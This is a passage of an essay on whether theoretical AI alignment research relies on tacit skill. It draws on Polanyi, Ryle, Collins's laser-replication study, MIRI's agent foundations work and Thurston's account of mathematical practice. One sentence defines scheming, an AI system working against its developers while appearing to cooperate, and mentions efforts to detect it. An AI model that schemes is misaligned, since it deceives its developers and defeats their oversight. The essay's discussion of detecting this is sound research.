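# Tacit skill in conceptual and mathematical alignment research

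## Tacit knowledge and theoretical alignment research

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot, or does not, fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Sociologists have studied it closely in laboratories, where an experimenter may get an apparatus to work and write up the method, then find that readers cannot repeat it. Theory looks different because a mathematical paper includes its definitions and proofs, so it seems that a reader who works hard enough will learn everything the author knew.

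Conceptual alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, mainly through argument, definition and mathematics rather than experiments on models. If this work depends on skill that is hard to pass on, as experiments do, newcomers cannot learn it from papers alone, and the field can grow only as fast as its few experienced people can take on apprentices. Otherwise, better textbooks might be enough.

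### Polanyi's claim

The modern idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cycling and swimming. A cyclist keeps her balance with no idea, or quite a wrong idea, of how she does it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal awareness of the thing we attend to from subsidiary awareness of the things we rely on in order to attend to it. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he loses the stroke. Similarly, we recognise a friend's face at a glance by relying on features we could not list.

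Polanyi argued that no one can fully tell what a skilled person knows, even though motion studies can break a skill into its parts and teachers do teach skills. His reasons were that the cyclist could ride before anyone did the motion study, and that a pupil who has learned all the parts still has to discover how to put them together. If an instruction works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, it has left something for the pupil to discover.

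Polanyi applied the claim to mathematics as well as to physical skills and laboratory work. Mathematics is the main case in his earlier paper *Problem Solving* (1957). Some problems can be solved by systematic search. A person can search a flat inch by inch for a lost pen, or in principle inspect every arrangement of a sliding-tile puzzle, though Alan Turing had counted more than 20 trillion arrangements for one common kind. Most mathematical problems require the solver to leap across what Polanyi called a logical gap between what she knows and what she is looking for. He thought she can do this because she senses whether she is getting closer, and that random guesses would get her nowhere, even if she followed the best available rules of method.

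Polanyi drew his evidence mostly from ordinary mathematical practice. Teachers make students work through problems because reading the theorems is not enough, and even maxims for solving problems, such as "look at the unknown", take practice to use. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard reported that he made more slips in calculation than his pupils but caught them sooner, because the result did not look right. Polanyi added that even a formal proof proves nothing until it gives someone the tacit conviction that it is binding.

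In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi argued that mathematics has a larger personal component than natural science. He wrote that experience can verify a scientific theory, whereas people come to accept a mathematical system through a gradual process he called validation, which generally involves more personal participation. Corfield (2008) quotes the passage in *Michael Polanyi and Personal Knowledge* while arguing that philosophers have treated the two disciplines too differently. If Polanyi was right, the common assumption that theory is the impersonal, fully written-down part of science is close to backwards. But he was describing how people come to accept mathematics, which leaves open how they learn to do it.

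His argument from teaching is good evidence that mathematical skill takes practice, but weak evidence that it takes a teacher. A student working alone through a book of problems with an answer key is also practising. If she learns to do the mathematics, her skill may be tacit in Polanyi's sense even though she needed only a text to learn it.

### Ryle's regress and the Tortoise

A second argument comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he attacked the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then obeying it. He described a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player memorises them all but may still play stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and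 cannot apply it.

The general argument is a regress. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the agent has first considered a suitable rule. People can consider rules well or badly, so to consider a rule intelligently, the agent would first have to consider another rule, and so on without end. No intelligent act could ever begin. Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point about instruction manuals in *Acting Automatically*. If every skill needed instructions, then following instructions, which is a skill, would need its own instructions.

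Ryle borrowed a worked case from Lewis Carroll, the logician and author of the Alice books. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the Tortoise dictate a small piece of Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down, and asks why he must now accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. That statement becomes D, which the Tortoise also grants, and E follows in the same way. Some months later the notebook is nearly full. By the Tortoise's count it contains a thousand and one steps, and he still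 has not accepted Z.

Achilles keeps supplying premises where the Tortoise needs a rule of inference. The premise C is (A ∧ B) → Z. To get from A, B and C to Z, a reasoner has to use modus ponens, the rule that takes her from P and P → Q to Q. Writing that step down as another premise gives D, and using D requires modus ponens again. A formal system with no rules of inference proves nothing beyond its axioms, however many it has, so at some point a reasoner has to apply a rule instead of adding another premise. In their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that the dialogue drew no response in Carroll's lifetime and is now a classic of the philosophy of logic.

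Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is an ability, and that pupils learn mathematics, like philosophy and tactics, through exercises, with criticism and examples, rather than by collecting truths.

The regress argument proves less about theoretical research than it may seem to. It applies to every skill, including baking from a recipe, and most schoolchildren need no special help to make the inference that Carroll's Tortoise refuses to make. The argument shows that a text can never convey a whole skill, but not how much a text leaves out in a given field or whether an ordinary educated reader can supply the rest. Ryle held that people can extract principles from good practice and put them in manuals, where they help the half-trained.

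Other philosophers reject the distinction. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in *Knowing How* (2001), argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. A spectator could know this by watching, so Stanley and Williamson add that the cyclist grasps the way "under a practical mode of presentation", roughly, in the form in which she would use it. They also deny that the regress arises, since people use facts without stopping to consider them. Someone who turns a doorknob to leave a room knows that turning it will open the door, but does not first contemplate that proposition. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, has also questioned whether these are two types of knowledge.

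Defenders of Ryle think this reply misses his point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* interprets him as attacking the idea that intelligence requires special inner acts of considering truths, and objects that a reply framed in terms of mental states of grasping propositions assumes what he disputed. The question of transmission does not depend on settling this dispute, because even if Stanley and Williamson are right, a fact that someone grasps only in a practical form may be impossible to convey to a stranger in writing.

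### Kinds and senses of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins made tacit knowledge a subject of fieldwork with his study of laser builders. He classifies it by why it stays unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell but have not told, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or do not realise that the reader needs it. Archimedes, for example, found some of his geometrical results by a mechanical argument, imagining shapes balanced on a lever, and then proved them separately in the accepted style. Readers could not learn about the lever from those proofs alone. He could explain the argument in words, and did so in the *Method*, but modern mathematicians had no text of that work until a scholar read one in a reused manuscript in 1906.

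Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Theoretical work has no clear equivalent. Collins counts the brain as part of the body, so Hadamard's sense that a sum looked wrong could count as somatic. But the label would then add little to the older phrase "mathematical intuition", which means a sense, before there is a proof, that a statement is true or an approach will work.

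Collective tacit knowledge is what a person can learn only by living in a community. In theoretical research, the closest equivalent is a shared sense of which results matter. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* reproduced in nLab's *Michael Polanyi*, Polanyi writes that modern mathematics survives only because universities, journals and meetings maintain one system of values among specialists, each of whom understands at most a tiny fraction of the whole. He thought nobody could restore such a community once it had broken up.

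Some writers on tacit knowledge mean none of these. In *‘Tacit knowledge’*, Gourlay reviewed empirical studies that use the phrase and found eight different uses, two about groups or organisations and six about individuals. The six differ enough that evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

| Use of the phrase for individuals | An example from Gourlay's survey | Tacit in the sense used here? |
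|---|---|---|
| Someone can do a thing but cannot give an account of it | Setting up a delicate experiment | Yes |
| Someone has a feeling she cannot explain, with no check on whether it was right | A kiln operator who thinks the kiln sounds wrong | Only if such feelings prove reliable |
| An expert acts without thinking on something she once learned explicitly and can recall | A doctor's immediate diagnosis | Yes, while it stays out of the texts |
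| Innate dispositions shape what someone does | Trainee teachers' first ideas about learning | No, this is closer to talent |
| A culture shapes what someone does | Following social conventions | Yes |
| One person knows a thing and could say it, and another does not know it | Workers who know of a leak that managers do not | Yes, while it stays out of the texts |

Gourlay would drop the third and last uses, arguing that people who can say what they know do not have tacit knowledge. The wider sense is more useful for a question about learning from texts, because a reader who has only the paper is equally stuck whether the author could not explain a step or never thought to.

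Gourlay also warns that, whichever sense of tacit knowledge is meant, observers usually infer it from success and have no independent check on the inference. Collins wrote that the laser builders knew "tacitly" that one electrical lead had to be short. Gourlay replies that they had no idea the length mattered, and that it stretches language to call this knowledge. A theorist who has one good idea may likewise have no tacit knowledge to pass on.

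### Agent foundations, deconfusion and research taste

Agent foundations, the most mathematical branch of conceptual alignment research, is the study of what agents, goals, beliefs and self-reference are, with the aim of making alignment problems precise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, published its first research agenda under that name in 2014. In a 2018 update, Nate Soares, then its executive director, described the main concern as embedded agency, meaning reasoners that are smaller than the world they reason about, have no sharp boundary with it, and must reason about themselves.

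Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is an example of a finished result. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, so it can't represent uncertainty about whether an unproved theorem is true. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where each mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss. They prove that this condition implies, among other things, that the prices settle into consistent probabilities in the limit, and they give an algorithm that meets the condition but is far too slow for practical use. If no efficient method can find a pattern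 in the digits of π, a logical inductor eventually learns to assign about 10% to each possible value of a distant digit that it has not had time to compute.

The definition, the algorithm and the proofs are all in print, but a reader could check every line and still lack the tacit skill of coming up with the next definition of that kind.

MIRI calls the aim of such work deconfusion, which Soares explains as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he was no longer confused. He didn't have Georg Cantor's talent, but he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He also cites Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell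 turned into a few lines of mathematics. These cases suggest that once someone has cleared up a confusion, others can learn the result from a book, but they don't show whether a book can teach anyone to clear up a new one.

Research taste is judgement about which problems, definitions and approaches are worth pursuing. Soares uses the term without defining it, and reports that MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit" on taste from the people it hired. An employer might require this because taste is slow to teach or because it thinks nobody can teach it, so the policy is weak evidence about whether taste can be taught. Polanyi described much the same ability in 1957. A researcher choosing a problem has to guess how hard it will be, whether she is able to solve it, and whether the answer will be worth the effort, all before anyone knows the answer. Polanyi believed that scientists do this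 fairly reliably, but he did not measure it.

### Texts against personal contact

Testimony from the people who have a skill like this is not enough to show that it is tacit and not merely rare, for the reason Gourlay gives. A better test compares two ways of learning. If people who study the available texts fail to acquire the skill, and similar people who talk and work with someone who has it succeed, the skill is tacit. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* similarly rates apprenticeship as far more effective than instruction for learning the tacit part of a skill. If people can acquire the skill from the texts alone, somebody has codified it, that is, written it down so that a stranger can learn it by reading and practising.

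Comparing apprentices with readers is fair only if a text tries to teach the skill and the readers do the exercises. MIRI's decision in 2018 to stop sharing most of its research by default would have kept outsiders ignorant even of things they could have learned from a text. The apprentices should also be no more able than the readers at the start, which is hard to arrange when experts choose their apprentices. Contact with experts should pass on an ability to do new work, not just news of unpublished results. Finally, a failure of today's texts may be temporary, because if the missing knowledge is relational, someone can eventually write it down, as Archimedes did.

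If people do not learn a skill from texts or from months of working beside those who are supposed to have it, tacit knowledge does not explain the failure. The learners may lack the talent, the field may have no agreed way to tell good work from bad, or the teachers may not have the skill themselves.

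## The view that tacit skill comes from hands-on work

Harry Collins studied British physicists' attempts to copy a new device, the TEA laser, from laboratories in North America. His study is the best-known comparison between learning a skill from texts and learning it from people, and the strongest evidence for the view that tacit skill comes from hands-on work with equipment.

### The TEA laser

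TEA stands for transversely excited atmospheric pressure. Until the late 1960s nobody had run a gas laser of this kind above about half an atmosphere, because electricity tends to arc through dense gas instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by using electrical pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

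Collins (1974, *The TEA Set*) located seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser in the summer of 1971. He asked each for the names of others. To find any builders he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but he found no more. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American ones that had passed the technique to Britain.

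News of the laser reached Britain in January 1970 through a short note in *New Scientist*, and a journal article followed in June. Builders could also read preprints, internal reports and papers citing that article, which appeared at about thirteen a quarter. Several people tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. Those who got one working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved someone moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. In every transfer, the source had built a working laser. People twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

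In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the readers lacked. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, so a builder with only the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode would be too long, and its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, would stop the laser from working. A builder who had visited another laboratory would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode on a metal frame, and would have copied the frame.

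Contact with a source laboratory did not always help. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. A laboratory that tried found the job impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the loss from not knowing that rough shaping was enough at perhaps six months and £2,000. The source laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers, so even an honest and patient expert could leave out something crucial or insist on something irrelevant.

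Some physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Much of what readers lacked was therefore relational tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that someone could have told them. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but when an American laboratory set out to follow it, its staff began by telephoning the authors. Collins wrote before the laboratory had finished, so we can't tell from his study whether a full set of instructions would have been enough.

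Collins was more hopeful about texts in a later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Physicists had needed years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Collins again found personal contact important, but suggested that adding a little information to experimental reports could help others repeat results.

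### Know-how as a reason for empirical alignment work

A similar idea about practical skill appears in Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which argues for doing alignment research on real models. Its starting example is GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, which had learned enough about illness that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default imitated a random internet user. Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted researchers to find ways of getting the best advice out of such a model when it has more relevant information than the people supervising it.

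One method she proposed is sandwiching. Researchers first train a model on a task with feedback from experts, such as translation with feedback from people fluent in both languages. They then try to reach the same quality using only feedback from people who are fluent in one of the languages and barely know the other. These people might get help from other models or split the problem into parts. Because the researchers know what expert supervision can achieve, they can tell how far the weaker supervisors fall short.

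Cotra gave three reasons why such projects would reduce the long-run risk from AI, and one was the practical know-how they would produce. She expected alignment to depend on learning from human feedback, and success to depend partly on low-level details, such as whom to use as judges, how much practice to give them, how to word the questions, and how to combine answers and catch mistakes. Working on today's models would build "tools, infrastructure, best practices, and tricks of the trade". She thought people would develop most of this eventually, but that getting it sooner would matter if powerful AI came quickly.

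Cotra's main example was a 2020 project led by Paul Christiano, in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. According to her, they got better results than the simplest version of the method would have given because they worked out how to train the human raters, ask them easier questions and control the quality of their answers. These details resemble the position of the capacitor. A one-line description such as "train on human ratings" leaves them out, and someone who has run such a project is more likely to get them right.

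It is a good argument for doing experiments early, but the know-how Cotra describes doesn't have to stay tacit. Her list includes platforms that would let researchers collect good feedback "at the push of a button". Once such a platform exists, newcomers can use it without having the skills of the people who built it.

She did not claim that conceptual research needs less skill of this kind. She called much of it foggy, and thought it very hard to make progress in it without a special sort of inspiration or a "taste" that is difficult to define. She thought newcomers could enter empirical work more easily. In her view, a strong generalist with a software background could retrain in six to twelve months and contribute to empirical projects, provided that a lead researcher had the taste.

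The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* also supports empirical work, but because it would improve the evaluation of alignment research. AI systems working as empirical researchers could test a huge number of ways to supervise other AI systems and to detect scheming, in which an AI system works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. This argument does not rely on tacit skill, since people who did not run a test can still read and use its results.

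### The argument from checkable texts

So far the case concerns experiments. To conclude that theory is different, someone has to add a claim about theory. Reconstructed premise by premise, the argument is:

1. An experiment leaves much of the skill behind it in people's hands and in their equipment, where readers cannot get at it.
2. The product of theoretical work is a text.
3. Any trained reader can check that text.
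4. Therefore theoretical work needs little tacit skill.

The laser study supports the first premise, with the reservation that some of the missing skill was merely unpublished.

The second premise is true of a finished theorem, but less clearly true of deconfusion. In MIRI's 2018 update, Nate Soares wrote that the logical induction paper excited him because MIRI could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody there could do a few years earlier. No particular theorem or algorithm in the paper was the source of his excitement. He apologised that his own academic papers did a poor job of saying what he had been confused about beforehand. He also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood the motivation for the research. The papers did not convey to these readers everything the research had produced, although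 Soares might have been able to write the rest down.

The third premise is strongest for proofs. A reader can check a proof line by line, and a computer can check a formal one, even if a paper omits much of what its author understands, as the mathematician William Thurston argued. But most conceptual alignment research also proposes definitions, and a proof cannot establish that a definition captures what it should. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor has certain properties, but whether those properties amount to good reasoning under uncertainty is a matter of judgement, and trained readers can disagree about it. Cotra thought funders and peers would find it easier to tell whether an empirical paper was progress than whether a conceptual one was, while the checkability argument implies the opposite.

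Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because checking a result is a different skill from producing one. The TEA laser is a counterexample to the inference that an easy check means little tacit skill is needed. Collins chose it partly because success was easy to identify, since the laser either operates or it doesn't. All the builders could make that check, but those working only from texts could not build a working laser.

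A defender of the argument can point out that a reader of a physics paper still has to build the laser, while a reader of a proof already has the theorem and can use it without rediscovering it. Theorists can therefore share results without sharing the skill that produced them. This difference matters less for the growth of a field, which needs people who can produce new results.

The other difference, that a failed proof is easier to diagnose than a failed laser, supports the argument best. When a laser fails, the failure doesn't show the builder whether the problem is the lead, the electrodes or the gas. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why theirs failed, and gave up. When a proof fails, it fails at some line, and a careful student can often find that line herself. Because she can get this feedback without a teacher, she might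 acquire a good deal of skill by practising alone, even if nobody could put that skill into words. But this feedback covers only her proofs, so she could spend a year proving things about an unhelpful definition without realising it.

Collins held that all knowledge, including pure theory, rests partly on tacit rules. His example was elementary algebra. A teacher can tell a pupil to collect all the *x*'s on one side of an equation, but the pupil also has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, that it stands for the same number throughout a problem, and that it may stand for a different number in the next one. Teachers don't cover this in any particular week, and a list of every past use of *x* would not tell the pupil how to use it next time.

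Surveys had suggested that theorists were unaware of learning much outside formal channels such as journals. Collins replied that people can fail to notice where their knowledge comes from. He studied experimenters because their skill shows in visible objects, and admitted that he did not know how to observe the same process in theorists. His evidence therefore leaves open whether theorists learn much outside formal channels. His algebra example shows only that mathematics needs some tacit skill of a kind that nearly every schoolchild picks up.

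### What theorists have learned from texts

Theorists have their own evidence that texts can convey most of a skill. Soares saw a pattern in the history of science: one person holds a mostly correct set of intuitions for a long time, and then someone makes them precise enough for others to learn. Maxwell's equations did this for Faraday's notes on electromagnetism. Soares found Archimedes even more striking, because he did useful work in both integral and differential calculus about two thousand years before people could pass calculus on. Soares thought knowledge in both fields began to accumulate properly and quickly only after it was formalized.

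The case of calculus is stronger than it first appears, because students who learn it can find areas themselves as well as check what Archimedes found. To get the area under the curve *y* = *x*² between 0 and 1, a student applies a rule that turns *x*² into *x*³/3, puts in the two endpoints, and gets 1/3. Archimedes needed ingenuity to find areas of this sort. The textbook passes on a way of producing answers, which the checkability argument does not provide.

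However, the textbook makes routine only the problems that calculus was invented to solve. Someone who wants to do for alignment what Maxwell did for electromagnetism has to work before the formalization exists, and Soares described MIRI as being at that stage in 2018. He called most of its research at the time a form of rambling, at best like Faraday's journal. By his account, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work, so a very unpolished text was enough for one exceptional reader. But he also believed that advances of this kind regularly come from small communities "thinking the right kinds of thoughts", which seems closer to learning by apprenticeship than to learning from reading.

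Soares's own career is the closest thing to a direct test. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, Soares (2014) describes how he taught himself the mathematics behind MIRI's research while working as a programmer at Google. Between 11 August and 12 December 2013, he read seven textbooks, finishing five, in just under 500 hours. He did the exercises, restated the hard parts in his own words, and asked about some of what he still didn't understand on a question-and-answer website. He also studied several of MIRI's papers and summarized two.

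MIRI then invited him to the first two days of a research workshop in December, with the option of staying longer if things went well. He stayed, and helped the MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein discover a result about tiling agents, which are agents that can trust successors similar to themselves. MIRI made him an unpaid research associate, and he joined full time on 1 April 2014. About a year after the post, he reported having written twelve papers, nine as primary author.

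Soares concluded that "there is no magic to it", and his account shows that one person became able to contribute with very little personal contact beforehand. If he learned a crucial skill at the workshop, he did so within days. But he was not a typical reader. He had been two years ahead of his classmates in mathematics, had won regional competitions, and had a computer science degree and years of professional programming experience. He also got his first result in a room with experienced researchers, and nearly all the papers came after he had started working with them. He warned readers that he was a single data point. His story is good evidence that texts can teach the background mathematics to an able reader, but it doesn't show whether he would have found the tiling result, or known that it was worth finding, if he had stayed at home.

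Within a year of that workshop, MIRI tried to help others follow the same route. Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* set out what a newcomer should study, starting with set theory, computability, logic and probability, and often specified which chapters to read. It then listed papers for each research topic in a suggested order. MIRI (2014) announced the guide in November as a replacement for an earlier course list by Louie Helm, which had started Soares on his own studies. Soares told readers not to grind through material for its own sake, and to switch topics if one didn't interest them.

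Soares described two usual ways of joining MIRI. One was to attend a workshop and build a relationship with the researchers in person. The other was to read the posts on MIRI's research forum, choose an open problem and solve it. If many strangers had joined the second way, that would be strong evidence that texts are enough. But Soares warned that the forum's posts could be quite opaque, because their authors wrote them for people who already shared their context.

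An example in the guide shows how far such a text can take a reader. A short computer program represents a universe and contains a smaller program, the agent, which chooses among three actions. Action One leads to a low outcome, Two to a medium one and Three to a high one. The agent prefers the high outcome but has a mistaken model in which Two leads to it, so it chooses Two and gets the medium outcome. Because the agent is a fixed program that always outputs Two, the claim that it would have done better with Three has no clear meaning, even though it seems obvious. A reader with no special training can follow this in a few minutes and see that decision theory is missing something. The guide lists papers on partial solutions, and Soares wrote that nobody yet had a satisfactory theory to replace them.

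MIRI had promised to update the guide regularly as new lines of research opened up. In 2019, it added a note saying that it had made only light updates since 2015 and directing readers to newer material and to its workshops.

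## What mathematicians say a written proof leaves out

Several well-known mathematicians have denied that a published proof contains everything its author knows. Of these, philosophers and teachers most often quote William Thurston, a topologist who won the Fields Medal. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in print that some mathematicians, including Thurston, were claiming theorems before publishing full proofs. Thurston (1993) replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that they had misunderstood what mathematicians produce. He argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only one way of passing it on.

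### Seven ways to think of a derivative

Thurston's first example, from elementary calculus, is the derivative of a function, which measures how fast the function's output changes as its input changes. He lists seven ways to think about the derivative, which all give the same answer. For *x*² at *x* = 3, the answer is 6.

| Way of thinking | Applied to *x*² at *x* = 3 |
|---|---|
| Infinitesimal | If *x* grows by an infinitely small amount, *x*² grows by six times as much |
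| Symbolic | A rule turns *x*² into 2*x*, and 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Logical | For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if Δ*x* is not zero but lies within δ of it, ((3 + Δ*x*)² − 9)/Δ*x* lies within ε of 6 |
| Geometric | The line that touches the curve at that point has slope 6 |
| Rate | A ball that has rolled *t*² metres after *t* seconds is moving at 6 metres per second when *t* = 3 |
| Approximation | Near 3, the best straight-line substitute for *x*² is 9 + 6(*x* − 3), which gives 9.06 at 3.01, where the true value is 9.0601 |
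| Microscopic | Under a stronger and stronger microscope, the curve looks more and more like a straight line of slope 6 |

Thurston's seven descriptions of the derivative are ways of thinking about it, not rival definitions. A rigorous textbook uses the logical version as its definition. A student who knows only that version can prove that the derivative of x² at 3 is 6, but she may not see that she can use this to estimate 3.01² in her head, which is obvious to someone who thinks of the derivative as an approximation. Thurston wrote that the differences between the seven start to disappear once someone translates them into formal definitions, unless the writer makes a great effort to preserve them.

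But Thurston's list explains each entry in a sentence or two, so most of what the formal definition omits is relational tacit knowledge, which someone could have told the reader. The work that comes after reading is harder to convey. Thurston remembered spending a lot of time practising with each idea and reconciling it with the others, which a student can do alone.

### Minutes, an hour, or days

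Thurston wrote that someone who proves a significant theorem can often explain it to a colleague in the same subfield within minutes. Explaining it to an audience from the subfield takes an hour's talk, and the same people would need hours or days to read the 15- or 20-page paper. In conversation, people draw, gesture and make sound effects, and the listener can ask about whatever confuses her. In a paper, the writer has to translate the idea into symbols and logic, and each reader has to translate it back.

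Readers do understand the proof in the end, so this shows only that papers are slow. The quick explanation also works only for someone who already knows how people in the subfield think. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts and slow to explain to topologists. If any skill here is hard to pass on, it is the background that makes the two-minute explanation possible. Thurston thought people acquired it through informal contact, by copying each other's ways of thinking.

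That background changes how someone reads. In a field he knew, he would look over several paragraphs of equations, recognise the idea behind them, and feel he could write out the details himself more easily than follow the paper's. Outsiders find the same equations unhelpful or even misleading.

Some of what mathematicians in a subfield knew was not in print. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston did not really understand what a proof was, and he gradually caught on through seminars, papers and conversations with other students. He learned that authors could quote certain theorems without proof because everyone in the field accepted them, and that some of these might have no written source. People in the field also knew that certain published theorems were false and that certain published proofs were incomplete. A newcomer who relied only on the library would have believed them. When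 Thurston doubted something, he could ask, and people would give him a proof or send him to a person or document that had one, so this knowledge too depended on relationships between mathematicians.

Thurston also described how a field can lose its ideas. A group of mathematicians who talk to each other can keep a set of ideas alive for years, even if their papers record mostly formal machinery. Newcomers take the papers more literally, and the machinery gradually replaces the ideas. Thurston thought that young mathematicians counteract this by rediscovering the ideas for themselves, and that sometimes a mathematician helps by inventing a good name or definition. The word "manifold", for example, replaced a cumbersome description of a set of solutions that has coordinates near each point but no single system of coordinates for the whole. Thurston was not sure that experts understood more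 after the change, but it made the idea much easier to communicate.

The philosopher Paul Ernest tried to sort the parts of mathematics by how much of each is tacit. According to Frade (2005), in *The Tacit-Explicit Nature of Students’ Knowledge*, he counted accepted statements, accepted reasoning and proofs, and the problems worth solving as mainly explicit. He counted four other parts as mainly tacit:

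- the use of mathematical language and symbols
- views about mathematics as a whole, including what counts as a proof or a definition
- the use of procedures, methods, techniques and strategies
- aesthetic and personal values.

Ernest added the last two himself and took the rest of the list from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. What Thurston learned at Berkeley about proofs belongs with views about mathematics as a whole. Problems belong less clearly on the explicit side. Anyone can print a list of open problems, but choosing one takes the judgement that Polanyi described, and in a new field perhaps nobody has stated the problems yet. Frade looked for most of these parts in two Brazilian schoolboys who were learning to measure area. She suggested that methods and strategies might be the most tacit part, because an observer can't see the moment when someone chooses a technique. That makes the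 skill hard to study, though not necessarily hard to teach.

### Foliations and three-manifolds

Thurston had tried two ways of presenting his work, and he believed that the difference had decided what happened to two subjects.

The first was foliations. A foliation divides a space into layers, roughly as pages divide a book. Many geometers were working on them when he started as a graduate student. He quickly proved several major theorems, including one that identifies exactly which spaces have a foliation, and published the most important in the standard style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians told him they were giving or receiving advice to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it.

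Thurston blamed two things for the decline of foliation theory, which he thought still had interesting questions. First, his papers relied on nonstandard background that he had no room to explain, and they contained remarks such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation", which remained mysterious to most readers. Second, he had assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

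A few years later he turned to three-manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point but may have a more complicated overall shape. Over many years he had developed an intuition for how they relate to hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. He conjectured that, roughly, every three-manifold can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. Two or three years later he proved this geometrization conjecture for a large class called Haken manifolds. The conjecture went against thirty years of trends in topology, and topologists took a while to understand what it meant.

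This time he put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. He wrote notes for a graduate course and mailed a new batch every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on the notes. He also gave many talks and took part in the 1980 workshop. He was slow to publish everything he could prove, which left room for others, and some of them found different proofs of his theorem. By 1993 many mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and research in it was thriving.

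Readers learned from the written notes as well as from personal contact, since most of the people on the mailing list cannot have worked closely with him. In the notes, unlike in the foliation papers, he tried to communicate his real thoughts and not only his conclusions. The notes were still hard to use. Readers typically replied that they were beautiful, but that a seminar had needed three weeks to work out the details of one section. Groups of readers did come to understand them, slowly and with his replies available by post.

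The two cases differed in other ways, and credit may be the most important. If students avoided foliations because they expected Thurston to prove everything first, clearer papers would not have kept them. Work on three-manifolds also centred on a big open conjecture and drew on ten existing mathematical theories, so people from many fields had a reason to join. Thurston was probably better known by then, too. Both histories come from his own essay defending how he had handled his results. The cases suggest that correct published proofs are not enough to keep a young subject going, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference came from contact, better writing or the prospect of credit.

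### Finding a proof, judging a problem and seeing why

Mathematicians use the word "intuition" for at least three abilities, and a text may work well for teaching one but poorly for another.

The most famous account of finding a proof is Henri Poincaré's, in *Science and Method* (1908). He had been working on a class of functions when he left for a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, and checked the result when he got home. Poincaré thought that his mind had been combining ideas unconsciously, and that he became aware of the combinations that appealed to his sense of mathematical beauty. Jacques Hadamard developed this account in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), where he described preparation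 followed by unconscious incubation, sudden illumination, and verification.

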